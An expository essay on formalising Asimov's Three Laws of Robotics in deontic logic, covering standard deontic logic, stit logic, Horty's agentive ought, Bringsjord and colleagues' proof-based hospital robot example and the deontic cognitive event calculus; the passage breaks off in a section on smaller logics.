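# Formalising Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in Deontic Logic

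## Asimov's laws and the logic of obligation

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. The work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made it a full symbolic discipline in 1951, and people now use it to work out what follows from laws, contracts and software specifications. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised the Three Laws of Robotics for the robots in his stories. Because the laws are short, famous and apply to machines, they are an obvious test of whether anyone can write a code of robot ethics in symbols exact enough for a machine to reason with.

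Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should perform only those actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. They gave the Three Laws as an example of an ethical code, and remarked in a footnote that the laws need a more expressive logic than any the paper uses. Understanding that remark requires looking at the laws and then at a fair amount of logic, starting with the simplest kind.

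### The Three Laws

Asimov first set out all three laws together in "Runaround", a 1942 short story. He had used the First Law on its own in an earlier story, "Liar!". He credited the laws to his editor, John W. Campbell, and to a conversation they had in December 1940. Campbell said that Asimov already had the laws in mind and only needed to state them.

- **First Law.** "A robot may not injure a human being", nor may it let one "come to harm" by failing to act.
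- **Second Law.** A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, except when the First Law conflicts with them.
- **Third Law.** A robot "must protect its own existence", so long as doing so conflicts with neither of the other two laws.

(Bringsjord and colleagues print "harm" where Asimov has "injure" in the opening clause, so their version has one word for what Asimov expressed with two.)

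The laws are general, since "a robot" means every robot and "a human being" means every human being. The First Law covers two different violations, injuring a human being and allowing one to come to harm through inaction. Asimov traced the part about inaction to a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, in which a mock commandment forbids killing but excuses people from trying very hard to keep anyone alive. The laws also contain exceptions, because the Second gives way to the First and the Third gives way to both. The plot of "Runaround" comes from this ranking.

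### Propositional logic

The simplest logic has letters for whole sentences and a few symbols for joining them. The letter p might stand for "the patient is in pain", and so for the state of affairs it describes. The symbols are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if). Each is truth-functional, meaning that the truth of the compound sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. If q is "the alarm is on", then p → q is false only when the patient is in pain and the alarm is off.

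A logic also needs rules of proof. The best known is modus ponens: from p and p → q, infer q. Another is proof by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of what one wants and derives an absurdity. Bringsjord and colleagues combine the two to prove a small theorem that the Logic Theorist, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proved in 1956:

(p → q) → (¬q → ¬p)

Suppose that a patient's pain sets off an alarm, and that the alarm is off. If the patient were in pain, the alarm would be on by modus ponens, which contradicts the supposition that it is off. So the patient is not in pain. The formula is valid, meaning that it is true whatever sentences p and q stand for.

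"Ought" does not fit in this scheme because it is not truth-functional. Knowing that the patient is in pain does not tell us whether the patient ought to be in pain. Deontic logic therefore adds a new kind of symbol for "ought".

### The operator O

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is propositional logic plus one operator, O. The formula Op means "it ought to be that p". The other deontic notions are defined in terms of O. A proposition p is forbidden when O¬p holds, and permitted when ¬O¬p holds, meaning that its negation is not obligatory. SDL has two rules and three axiom schemas. A schema is a pattern in which any formula can replace p and q.

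| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | from a proof of p, infer Op | Whatever logic alone can prove ought to be the case |
| Rule | from p and p → q, infer q | Modus ponens, as before |
| A1 | every tautology | Everything valid in propositional logic stays valid |
| A2 | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If it ought to be that q holds whenever p does, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q |
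| A3 | Op → ¬O¬p | If p ought to be the case, its opposite ought not to be the case as well |

The rule in the top row applies only when p is a theorem, meaning that it can be proved from no assumptions. It therefore does not allow a step from "the patient is in pain" to "the patient ought to be in pain". One odd result of the rule is that something is always obligatory, even if only that logical truths be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), most logicians treat the rule as a convenience, and few have tried to defend it on its merits. A2 and A3 also have critics.

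As an example of a derivation in this system, let p be "the patient is warm" and q be "the patient is free of pain". The formula (p ∧ q) → q is a tautology, so O((p ∧ q) → q) holds by the rule for theorems. By A2, it follows that O(p ∧ q) → Oq. In words, if it ought to be that the patient is warm and free of pain, then it ought to be that the patient is free of pain.

The usual account of what makes an O-formula true relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. The worlds acceptable from a world i are those in which everything obligatory at i holds. Op is true at i when p is true in every world acceptable from i, and p is permitted at i when it is true in at least one of them. The only condition, called seriality, is that every world has at least one world acceptable from it. Seriality makes A3 valid, because if p is true in all the acceptable worlds, and there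 is at least one, then ¬p cannot be true in all of them. World i need not be acceptable from itself, so Op can be true at i while p is false there, as happens when an obligation is broken. This is why O, unlike "necessarily", does not obey the principle Op → p.

The operator O does not specify who must fulfil an obligation. It attaches to a sentence and yields another sentence, and Bringsjord and colleagues point out that neither an agent nor an action appears in it. "It ought to be that the patient is free of pain" assigns no task to the nurse, the surgeon or the robot. One could let p be "the robot gives the patient the drug", but SDL treats p as a single unit, so its rules cannot refer to the robot within it. A logic for the conduct of robots needs a way to represent which agent performs which action.

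### Seeing to it that

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) distinguishes four statements, no two of which are equivalent: the car will change lanes, the car sees to it that it changes lanes, the car can change lanes, and the car ought to change lanes. It uses cases like that of a car that skids on a wet road into the next lane, where the car changes lanes but not through any choice it made.

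Stit logic, named for the phrase "sees to it that", is a theory of the second statement. The philosophers Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed it on the assumption that time is a branching tree, in which each moment has one past and many possible futures. A complete path through the tree is called a history. At each moment an agent has several choices, and each choice rules out some histories. No agent can select a single history alone, because other agents are choosing at the same moment, and the theory assumes that every combination of their choices is possible.

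In an example adapted from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a car is behind a slower one and could overtake it by moving into the opposite lane, where another vehicle is approaching. The numbers are illustrative values of the outcomes, with higher values being better. They matter only once obligation is introduced.

| The car's choice | Oncoming driver turns off | Oncoming driver carries on |
|---|---|---|
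| Stay behind | in lane, no collision (2) | in lane, no collision (2) |
| Pull out | out of lane, no collision (1) | out of lane, collision (0) |

The formula [x] p means "x sees to it that p". It is true when p holds in every history that x's choice leaves open. If the car stays behind, it sees to it that there is no collision, since neither cell in that row contains one. If it pulls out and the oncoming driver turns off, there is also no collision, but the car has not seen to that, because its choice left a collision possible. In the bottom right cell, where there is a collision, neither the car nor the oncoming driver saw to it alone, since each one's choice was compatible with a safe outcome. Their choices guaranteed the collision only in combination, and stit logic can treat the two as a group that saw to it.

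The position of "not" now matters. ¬[x] p means that x does not see to it that p, while [x] ¬p means that x sees to it that p is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if Jane merely does not light a candle, someone else still may. If she sees to it that the candle is not lit, say by locking it in a box, nobody lights it. Jane can also see to neither outcome and leave the matter to others or to chance.

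Under this definition, an agent "sees to" everything that is settled anyway, such as the truths of arithmetic, because these hold in every history whatever the agent does. A variant called deliberative stit avoids this by requiring that p not already be settled. In a review of John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, the philosopher Paul McNamara (2004) raises a more serious worry. Someone fires a gun at you and the bullet hits, though a gust of wind could have blown it off course. Since no choice of the shooter's guaranteed the hit, the shooter did not see to it that you were hit, and McNamara comments that this "smacks of getting away with murder". The deliberative variant does not help. This is a real problem for a logic meant for rules about injury, because hardly any physical act guarantees its result.

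### What an agent ought to do

With [x] p in hand, there is a tempting way to express an agent's duty: put O in front. On this view, which goes by the name of the Meinong–Chisholm reduction, "Jane ought to light the candle" just means "it ought to be that Jane lights the candle". The philosopher John Horty rejected it. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, introduced a separate operator for what an agent ought to do, and a book of 2001, *Agency and Deontic Logic*, developed it at length. In this report's notation the operator is ⊙x p, "x ought to see to it that p". (Notation varies a good deal. The literature also has OB and ○ for the ought-to-be, and several other circled symbols for the agent's ought.)

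Horty's idea is to rank the agent's choices and to derive obligations from the ranking. It goes in four steps:

1. Give every history a value, a number that reflects how good it is.
2. Hold fixed what all the other agents do. Each combination of their choices is a state, like a column of the table above.
3. Compare the agent's choices state by state. Choice K′ is at least as good as choice K if, in every state, each history that K′ leaves open is at least as valuable as each history that K leaves open. If this holds and the reverse does not, K′ dominates K.
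4. Call a choice optimal if no other available choice dominates it. Then ⊙x p is true when every optimal choice guarantees p.

In the car example, if the oncoming driver turns off, staying behind is worth 2 and pulling out is worth 1. If the driver carries on, the values are 2 and 0. Staying behind is better in both states, so it dominates pulling out and is the only optimal choice. Because staying behind guarantees that the car is in its lane, the car ought to see to it that it stays in its lane. This conclusion does not depend on how likely the other driver is to turn off.

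The car also ought to see to anything else that staying behind guarantees. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that this might include a limit on the motor's energy consumption, even if no one considered energy when assigning the values. On this account, an obligation is whatever the best choices have in common, whether or not a rule-maker had it in mind.

The operator ⊙ satisfies the same basic principles as O, so an agent never has two obligations that contradict each other. It also satisfies the principle that ought implies can, which philosophers attribute to Kant. When an agent has finitely many choices, at least one is optimal, so if every optimal choice guarantees p, the agent can see to it that p.

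Horty's main argument against simply putting O in front of [x] p uses the example of a bet. An agent has five dollars and can either bet them or keep them. Winning leaves the agent with ten dollars and losing leaves nothing, and only money matters in the example.

| The agent's choice | The bet would win | The bet would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $10 | $0 |
| Keep the money | $5 | $5 |

For Horty, something ought to be the case when it holds in the best histories still possible. The best history here is the one in which the agent wins, and winning requires gambling, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. It doesn't follow that the agent ought to gamble, since the agent has no control over the result and no idea of the odds. The dominance test gives a more sensible answer. Gambling is better in one column and worse in the other, so neither choice dominates and both are optimal. Because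 one optimal choice is to gamble and the other is to refrain, the agent is not obliged to do either. "It ought to be that x gambles" is therefore true here even though "x ought to see to it that x gambles" is false.

Bringsjord and colleagues follow Horty and warn against reading "the agent ought to do this" as "it ought to be that the agent does this". Some philosophers are less sure that the bet proves the point. McNamara observes that the argument depends on the disputed principle that whatever is necessary for something that ought to be also ought to be. Without this principle, the inference from winning to gambling fails. The distinction between the two oughts still seems sound, because it is easy to recognise in ordinary English and the doubts concern only one argument for it.

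The dominance test, however, produces very few obligations. McNamara gives the example of an appointment that you can reach only by car. At any junction another driver might run a red light and kill you, in which case you would have done better to stay at home. Driving therefore does not dominate staying at home, so you have no obligation to keep the appointment. The obvious remedy is to weight outcomes by their probability, but Horty avoided this because he thought probabilities were often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other people's choices. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, do use probabilities, and add an ought that depends on what the agent believes. They describe an anaesthetist whose patient's chart wrongly shows an empty stomach. Giving the anaesthetic kills the patient, but based on the chart, the anaesthetist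 ought to have given it. Horty's original operator depends only on the real outcomes, so it cannot reflect that excuse.

### Quantifiers and decidability

Everything so far has concerned particular agents and particular sentences. To make general statements, logicians go inside the sentence. First-order logic has names for things, predicates that apply to them, and variables x and y that range over them, with two quantifiers: ∀x, "for every x", and ∃x, "for at least one x". Bringsjord and colleagues give this example:

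∀x∀y(Loves(x, y) → Loves(y, x))

Suppose that whenever x loves y, y loves x. Given the fact Loves(mary, tom), we can substitute Mary for x and Tom for y, then infer Loves(tom, mary) by modus ponens. This inference is not possible in propositional logic, where each of the three statements would be represented by a single letter with no connection to the others.

The variables of first-order logic range over things such as people, robots and hospitals. A further step is to let variables range over states of affairs. A variable of that kind stands where a whole sentence would stand, and a quantifier over it is a propositional quantifier. For example:

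∃p(⊙x p ∧ ¬p)

This means that x has left some duty undone, since there is a state of affairs which x ought to see to and which does not obtain. The quantifier lets the formula express this without identifying the duty. Otherwise one would have to write an endless disjunction beginning "x ought to see to it that the door is shut and it is not shut, or x ought to see to it that the light is off and it is not off, or …". The axiom schemas of SDL cannot replace the quantifier, even though p in them can be any formula. A schema is an instruction, given from outside the language, to accept every formula of a certain pattern. It cannot express "there is some p", and it cannot occur as part of a longer formula.

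The usual deontic stit languages cannot quantify over agents either. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) use a finite list of agent labels and give each label its own "sees to it" operator and its own "ought". The label is part of the operator, so ∀x cannot bind it.

The expressivity of a language is the range of things that one can state in it. Greater expressivity usually makes reasoning harder to automate, and can even make a logic undecidable. A logic is decidable if some mechanical procedure always settles, in a finite time, whether a formula is valid. Propositional logic is decidable by truth table. For example, (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) has two letters, so there are four combinations of true and false to check, and the formula is true in all four. First-order logic is not decidable, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently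 in 1936. A computer can search for a proof and will eventually find one if the formula is valid. If the formula is not valid, the search may go on for ever, and no general method can determine when to stop it.

Yuko Murakami gave a set of axioms for Horty's logic in 2004 and showed that the logic is decidable. Bringsjord and colleagues call the result MADL, for multi-agent deontic logic, and use it for their robots. Lyon and van Berkel have since supplied a procedure that returns either a proof of a formula or a situation in which it is false, so that a person can inspect the reason for the answer. Deciding a formula can still be slow, however. For stit logic without any oughts, Lyon and van Berkel cite a 2008 result that the difficulty depends on the number of agents. With one agent, deciding whether some situation makes a formula true is NP-complete, so finding such a situation may take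 very long, but checking a proposed one is quick. With several agents, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, and even checking can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

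## The view that the laws can be formalised in a richer logic

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an influential warning about where AI and other technologies were heading. Bringsjord and colleagues interpret it to mean that nobody can ensure that powerful robots will behave morally. In a 2006 reply, they argue that people can ensure this by requiring a proof that each action is permissible. On this view, Asimov's laws are one ethical code among many, and if a particular logic cannot express them, the solution is to use a more expressive logic.

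### From an ethical code to a proof

The method begins with a choice by humans and ends with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. For a hospital robot it would go like this:

1. Human overseers choose an ethical code. It may be utilitarian, Kantian or based on divine command. It may also mix theories, with a utilitarian rule for the dosage of painkillers, say, and a strict rule of duty for mercy killing. It has to classify the hospital's procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.
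2. Logicians translate the code into formulas of some logic.
3. They add an "ethics-free ontology". This supplies predicates such as Patient and Medication, and general truths about the world, for example that "later than" is a transitive relation.
4. They add facts about the place where the robot will work, such as the floor plan.
5. A theorem prover reasons from all these formulas together. Every meaningful action of the robot needs a proof that it is at least permissible.
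6. If the prover cannot settle a question, the overseers take over, using an interactive system that lets them direct the reasoning. The robot suspends its behaviour until they have finished.

The proofs are meant to establish that robots take only permissible actions and perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". Neither condition refers to harm or obedience, so both apply to any code, including Asimov's. A ban on impermissible actions would be too weak by itself, because a robot that stood in a corner all night might do nothing impermissible and still fail to deliver pain medication it was obliged to deliver.

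### Why use proofs

The best argument for the method is that proof gives a stronger reason to trust software than testing does. These seem to be the only two ways to establish that software is trustworthy. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that success in trials never guarantees success afterwards. A robot might handle a thousand patients correctly and kill the next one. A proof that the software will behave as expected covers every case that satisfies its premises.

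This is a real advantage, but it moves part of the risk to the formulas. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from them. Someone still has to check that they describe the ward correctly and mean what the ethicists meant, and much of that checking is empirical. To help people check, the authors insist on natural deduction, a style of proof that makes a supposition, works out what follows and then discharges it. Many automated provers instead use resolution, whose output hardly anyone can read. The authors also want the system to explain its proofs in ordinary English.

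They have other reasons for choosing logic. Ethicists already state their theories in sentences and argue from them, even when, like utilitarians, they also need numbers. Logic also has a long record of success in computer science, which grew out of it. A further reason was that, for the foreseeable future, one could not simply give a robot the Three Laws in English and tell it to obey, but language models now routinely take instructions in English. The case for translating a code into symbols therefore has to rest on the value of proof.

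The authors' claims for logic vary in strength. In the paper, they allow that some other approach might succeed, although they do not see one. In a talk the same year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) says more bluntly that "Logic is our only hope". He also argues that humans should stay involved because machines are "such dim reasoners".

### Two robots in intensive care

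The paper's worked example takes place in a hospital in 2020, then fourteen years away. Two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after H1, a patient on life support who is expected to recover. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose pain medication is very expensive. The example concerns two possible actions:

- *term*: ending H1's life support without human authorisation, in order to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die soon
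- *delay*: delaying H2's medication, in order to save the hospital money

There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and O is a code for R2 that is closer to common sense. (The code O is unrelated to the operator O.) The starred codes, J* and O*, extend J and O to both robots.

| Code | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → ⊙R1 term | R1 ought to see to it that H1's life support ends |
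| O | O → ⊙R2 ¬delay | R2 ought to see to it that H2's medication is not late |
| J* | (J* → J) ∧ (J* → ⊙R2 delay) | J holds, and R2 ought to see to it that the medication is late |
| O* | (O* → O) ∧ (O* → ⊙R1 ¬term) | O holds, and R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end |

(The paper's English gloss of J* names R1 as the robot that should delay the medication, but the formula has R2.)

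The authors then label the four possible outcomes. A minus sign means bad, a plus sign means good, and exclamation marks add emphasis.

| | R2 delivers the medication | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

Each cell stands for a formula. The top left cell, for example, is ([R1] ¬term ∧ [R2] ¬delay) → (+!!), which means that if R1 sees to it that life support continues and R2 sees to it that the medication is on time, the best outcome results.

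One more premise is necessary, since a code only tells the robots what they ought to do, while the outcomes depend on what they actually do. The authors assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to something:

⊙x ⊙x p → [x] p

They illustrate this with the difference between being obliged to arrive on time for a meeting and being obliged to have that obligation. On Horty's account, however, there is no difference. Whether x ought to see to it that p depends on the choices open to x, not on which of them x takes. If the obligation exists, it is therefore settled, and an agent trivially "sees to" whatever is settled. So every obligation is stringent, and the assumption means that the two robots do everything they ought to do. They compare the formula to a theorem of ordinary modal logic, but in Horty's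 logic it has to be an extra assumption, because an agent with several choices can take a bad one.

The system can now consider each code in turn and ask whether it proves the best outcome. For O*, the proof is short:

1. Suppose that O* holds.
2. Then O holds too, and ⊙R1 ¬term.
3. From O, ⊙R2 ¬delay.
4. Since the robots do what they ought, [R1] ¬term and [R2] ¬delay.
5. Therefore (+!!).

The other three queries fail. Code O gives R1 no instructions at all, so it is compatible with a night on which R2 delivers the medication and R1 ends H1's life support. One such possibility is enough to show that no proof exists. Under J, R1 ends life support, which rules out the best outcome, and under J* both patients suffer. In the authors' notation:

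| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| J ⊢ (+!!) | no |
| O ⊢ (+!!) | no |
| J* ⊢ (+!!) | no |
| O* ⊢ (+!!) | yes |

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Bringsjord and colleagues report that they have implemented the example and say readers can check it with any standard first-order prover by coding the deontic operators as functions.

The example shows that a machine can reason about whole codes as well as from them, and can pick out one that guarantees a desired result. But humans supplied all the ethical content, both the duties in the codes and the ranking of the outcomes, so the prover did not establish independently that killing H1 for organs is wrong. The approach is designed to leave ethical decisions to humans and have the machine work out reliably what follows from them.

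The example also makes little use of Horty's theory. If we read the outcome labels as values and applied the dominance test, keeping life support on would be better for R1 whatever R2 does, and delivering the medication would be better for R2 whatever R1 does. Both duties in O* would then follow from the values, and the duty in J would be false, without anyone having to choose a code. The labels are instead treated as bare symbols, so that the example stays neutral about whether utility is the right measure. The obligations are therefore premises, and almost any logic with an "ought" for named agents would have served as well.

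### The First Law in footnote 11

The hospital codes refer to R1 and R2 by name. If the hospital buys a third robot, someone has to write a new formula for it. Asimov's laws, by contrast, apply to any robot. In footnote 11 of the paper's preprint, where the authors call for a more expressive logic, they give "the sort of formalization required" for the First Law:

∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙x ¬p))

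Taken piece by piece:

- ∀x and ∀y range over individuals, such as robots and people, and ∀p ranges over states of affairs.
- Robot(x) ∧ Human(y) means that x is a robot and y is a human being.
- Injurious(p, y) means that p is injurious to y.
- ⊙x ¬p means that x ought to see to it that p is not the case.

The formula means that if any state of affairs p is injurious to any human being, every robot ought to see to it that p does not obtain. Because the ¬ comes after ⊙x, each robot has a duty to prevent p, rather than merely lacking a duty to bring p about.

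To apply the formula, one substitutes names for the variables, as with the lovers Tom and Mary. Put R1 for x, H1 for y and *term* for p. Given that R1 is a robot, that H1 is human and that ending life support is injurious to H1, two uses of modus ponens yield ⊙R1 ¬term. This is a duty that someone had to write into O* by hand. The same formula gives R2 its duty to H2. (It also makes each robot responsible for the other's patient, which O* does not.)

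MADL cannot express the First Law formula, which needs several things that MADL's language lacks. According to Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, the language contains sentence letters, terms for agents, an identity sign for those terms, truth-functional connectives and modal operators.

| Part of the formula | What it requires | What MADL has instead |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x, ∀y | variables for agents and other individuals, with quantifiers to bind them | terms for particular agents |
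| Robot(x), Human(y) | predicates that apply to individuals | only the identity sign |
| ∀p | a variable for states of affairs, with a quantifier to bind it | letters for sentences, which no quantifier can bind |
| Injurious(p, y) | a predicate that relates a state of affairs to a person | nothing comparable |

Adding first-order logic would handle the individuals and their predicates, but the variable p also needs a propositional quantifier. The formula still attaches its "ought" to an agent, as MADL does. Murakami makes this a rule of grammar, arguing that "Duty makes sense only when associated with action".

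The authors make a modest claim. They formalise only one of the three laws, and their "sort of" leaves room for a better version. They do not rule out a simpler logic. They also concede that the hospital example needs less expressivity than the laws "apparently" do, and say they kept it simple for a broad readership. The claim rests on the generality of the laws, which logicians would normally express with variables and quantifiers.

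Quantifiers also greatly reduce the number of formulas needed. Without them, a hospital with fifty robots, a thousand patients and a hundred possible injuries to each patient would need five million formulas to replace the one-line First Law formula. For comparison, Bringsjord and colleagues guess that an application of their method would need no more than four million formulas in total, including those about the building. They accept that greater expressivity makes proofs slower to find, but expect steady improvement in theorem provers to make up for it.

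### The deontic cognitive event calculus

The same research group later built a logic with many of the missing parts, called the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, both of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, describe it in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), a paper on how to automate a principle about unavoidable harm.

DCEC has two layers. The lower one is the event calculus, a first-order theory of how events change the world. It has variables for agents, moments, events, types of action and "fluents", which are conditions that can hold at one time and not at another, such as a person's being dead. Every variable has a sort, so a variable for agents cannot stand for a moment. The formula holds(f, t) means that fluent f holds at moment t, and happens(e, t) means that event e happens at moment t. The upper layer consists of operators for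 states of mind, communication and duty, most of which specify an agent and a time.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **P**(a, t, φ) | a perceives at t that φ |
| **K**(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| **B**(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| **D**(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| **I**(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| **S**(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| **C**(t, φ) | it is common knowledge at t that φ |
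| **O**(a, t, φ, χ) | at t, a has an obligation that χ, if φ holds |

Unlike the O of standard deontic logic (SDL), this **O** specifies who has the obligation, when, and under what condition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the condition blocks the well-known contradictions that arise in SDL when someone has already broken a duty, as well as other contradictions.

DCEC also has a different account of meaning. Its designers define each operator by the rules of inference that govern it and reject possible worlds. DCEC has no branching histories and no ranking of choices. Under one of its rules, an agent intends that χ if it believes that φ, believes that it has an obligation that χ if φ, and really does have that obligation. The hospital example depended on the assumption that robots do what they ought. In DCEC, a duty leads only to an intention, and only in an agent with the required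 beliefs. A robot that does not realise that H2 is in pain forms no intention to relieve the pain. MADL cannot represent that robot's ignorance because it has no operators for belief or intention.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend this much machinery by arguing that the "expressivity challenge is both quantificational and intensional". A context is intensional when swapping two names for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. In an example from *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe is the owner, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary first-order predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective does know this, which is a contradiction. Knowledge therefore needs an operator that blocks such substitutions, as do belief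 and intention.

The remark is about the doctrine of double effect, not Asimov, but it fits the First Law formula well. The formula has quantifiers at the front and an "ought" inside their scope, so it needs both kinds of expressivity together. In another paper from the group, quantifiers serve a different purpose. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler 2019) lists four requirements on a logic for ethics: operators for several states of mind, a time attached to each, a way for agents to have beliefs about themselves as themselves, and quantifiers. The quantifiers let the logic compare actions and rank them by their consequences. The paper does not mention needing them for general statements about every robot.

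### What the calculus has been used for

The doctrine of double effect is a principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. Such an action is allowed if it is not forbidden in itself, if the good outweighs the bad by enough, if the agent intends only the good effects, and if the bad effects are not the means to the good ones. (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a condition that the agent would rather not have had to act, but leave its formalisation for later because it requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.)

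They tested their formalisation on two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing the third person in front of it. Both actions kill one person to save two, so the verdicts can differ only over whether the death is a means of saving them. The program tests this by removing everything involving the third person from its description of the case and checking whether the two are still saved. They are still saved when the agent switches the trolley, so the program counts the death as a side effect and allows the action. It does not allow the push, because without the third person nothing stops the trolley. The authors call this test "far from perfect", but its verdicts on these two cases match most people's judgements.

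The program was fast. Simulating each scenario, with and without the action, took between about 0.6 and 1.1 seconds, and checking the doctrine's other conditions took roughly another second in total. But the two scenarios contained only 39 and 38 formulas, far fewer than four million. First-order logic is already undecidable, and the paper predicts efficiency problems eventually. It is "cautiously optimistic", because people who verify software face the same difficulty and usually get round it.

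The programmers gave the simulated agent its duty to save the two people as a premise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that they would have preferred the agent to derive this duty from something more basic. A general law against letting humans come to harm, as in Asimov's First Law, would be that kind of premise, but the simulation does not include one.

The group has used DCEC and related calculi on other problems. *Strength Factors* (2017), which extends these calculi to uncertain beliefs, mentions akrasia, or weakness of will, and the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reproduce the group's definition of akrasia in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. Roughly, an agent is akratic when it believes it ought to do one thing but desires to do another, knows it cannot do both, does what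 it desires because it desires it, and afterwards believes it should have done otherwise. The group demonstrated akrasia on a pair of real robots that were tempted to violate the principles of just war. A web page of the RAIR Lab, the group's home at Rensselaer, describes another demonstration, in which a robot in a moral dilemma looks for a creative way out, such as dividing a medkit in half, before it forces itself to choose.

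Partly for speed, the system that Bringsjord and Giancola describe puts DCEC near the top of a stack of reasoning methods. A fast, shallow method checks each situation first. If the situation seems to call for ethical thought, the next layer searches for a similar past case. The robot uses DCEC only if this search finds no good analogy.

These formalisations do not require a robot to run entirely on logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that the doctrine of double effect could also work as a checking layer on top of another system, even a neural network. The checker needs information about what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. If the system is a black box, the only way to learn its intentions is to ask it. The 2006 argument for proof over testing is then much weaker, because the premises about intention are only as reliable as the system's answers.

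### How close DCEC comes to the First Law

DCEC has variables for agents, predicates that apply to them, and an "ought" that specifies its agent. The grammar that Bringsjord and Giancola present explicitly includes "for every x". DCEC therefore supplies most of what MADL lacked, except ∀p. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider requiring an agent to respect double effect in every situation, they note that this would mean quantifying over formulas, which is "not supported" in their version of the calculus. A variable can range over fluents, however, because the event calculus treats fluents as objects. If every injury that matters is a fluent, such as being dead or being in pain, quantifying over fluents may be enough for the First Law.

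The First Law formula also does not fit the grammar in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. The formula obliges robots to prevent states of affairs, but the grammar allows obligations only to perform or not to perform an action. The paper's own trolley simulation breaks this restriction, because the agent's obligation there is that two people never be dead. The mismatch seems easy to fix, particularly as the smaller calculus of Govindarajulu and colleagues allows any formula as the content of an obligation.

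Automating the reasoning is harder. The group's prover, ShadowProver, alternates between an ordinary first-order prover and the special rules for the operators. Before each first-order step, it replaces every formula that begins with an operator with a single letter, so that the first-order prover cannot make substitutions inside the formula. This prevents the mistake about Moe, but it also blocks the substitution needed to apply a general law. To get from "every robot ought to keep H1 alive" to "R1 ought to keep H1 alive", the prover has to replace x with R1 inside the "ought", and the single letter contains no x. The calculus permits the inference, but the algorithm as Govindarajulu and colleagues sketch it has no step that carries it out. They leave it to future work to prove that the algorithm finds every proof it should. The small calculus in their sketch also has a fixed, finite list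 of agents.

None of these works formalises the Three Laws or improves on the formula in footnote 11. A limited search found no work by the group from 2025 or 2026, though some may exist. The most recent source found is a publication list from the RAIR Lab (2022), which includes Giancola and Bringsjord's "Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal Logic Proofs". The group was still working on how to generate plain-English explanations sixteen years after it proposed that robots use them to justify their actions to overseers.

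## The view that a small logic is enough for a given robot

On this view, the First Law may need a richer logic when stated for all robots, but an engineer only ever has to deal with particular ones. A hospital with two robots, for example, needs rules only for those two, the patients on the ward and the harms that could come to them there. If all of these can be listed, the rules can be written without quantifiers, by replacing "every" with particular statements joined by "and".

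The intensive care unit makes a convenient example. In the First Law formula, put R1 and R2 for x, H1 and H2 for y, and *term* and *delay* for p. Suppose that ending life support injures H1, that late medication injures H2, and that nothing else on the list injures anyone. The formula then reduces to four duties:

⊙R1 ¬term ∧ ⊙R1 ¬delay ∧ ⊙R2 ¬term ∧ ⊙R2 ¬delay

This formula has no variables and belongs to MADL, so a program can always determine what follows from it.

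Work by two research groups supports this view, although neither group presents it as a reply to footnote 11. One group handled the hospital example in a logic even simpler than MADL. The other built a robot that uses the Three Laws as its code.

### The hospital example in standard deontic logic

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, redid the hospital example in SDL. Few theorem provers specialise in deontic logic, so the researchers translated the problem into a form that Hyper, an existing prover, could handle. They write □ for "it ought to be that" and ◊ for "it is permitted that", which avoids confusion with the code O.

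SDL has no place for an agent, so they put the robots inside the sentence letters. The letter act(R1, term) stands for "R1 ends life support". It looks like a predicate, but SDL treats it as a single unit. One duty in the code O* changes as follows:

| Logic | Formula |
|---|---|
| MADL | O* → ⊙R1 ¬term |
| SDL | O* → □¬act(R1, term) |
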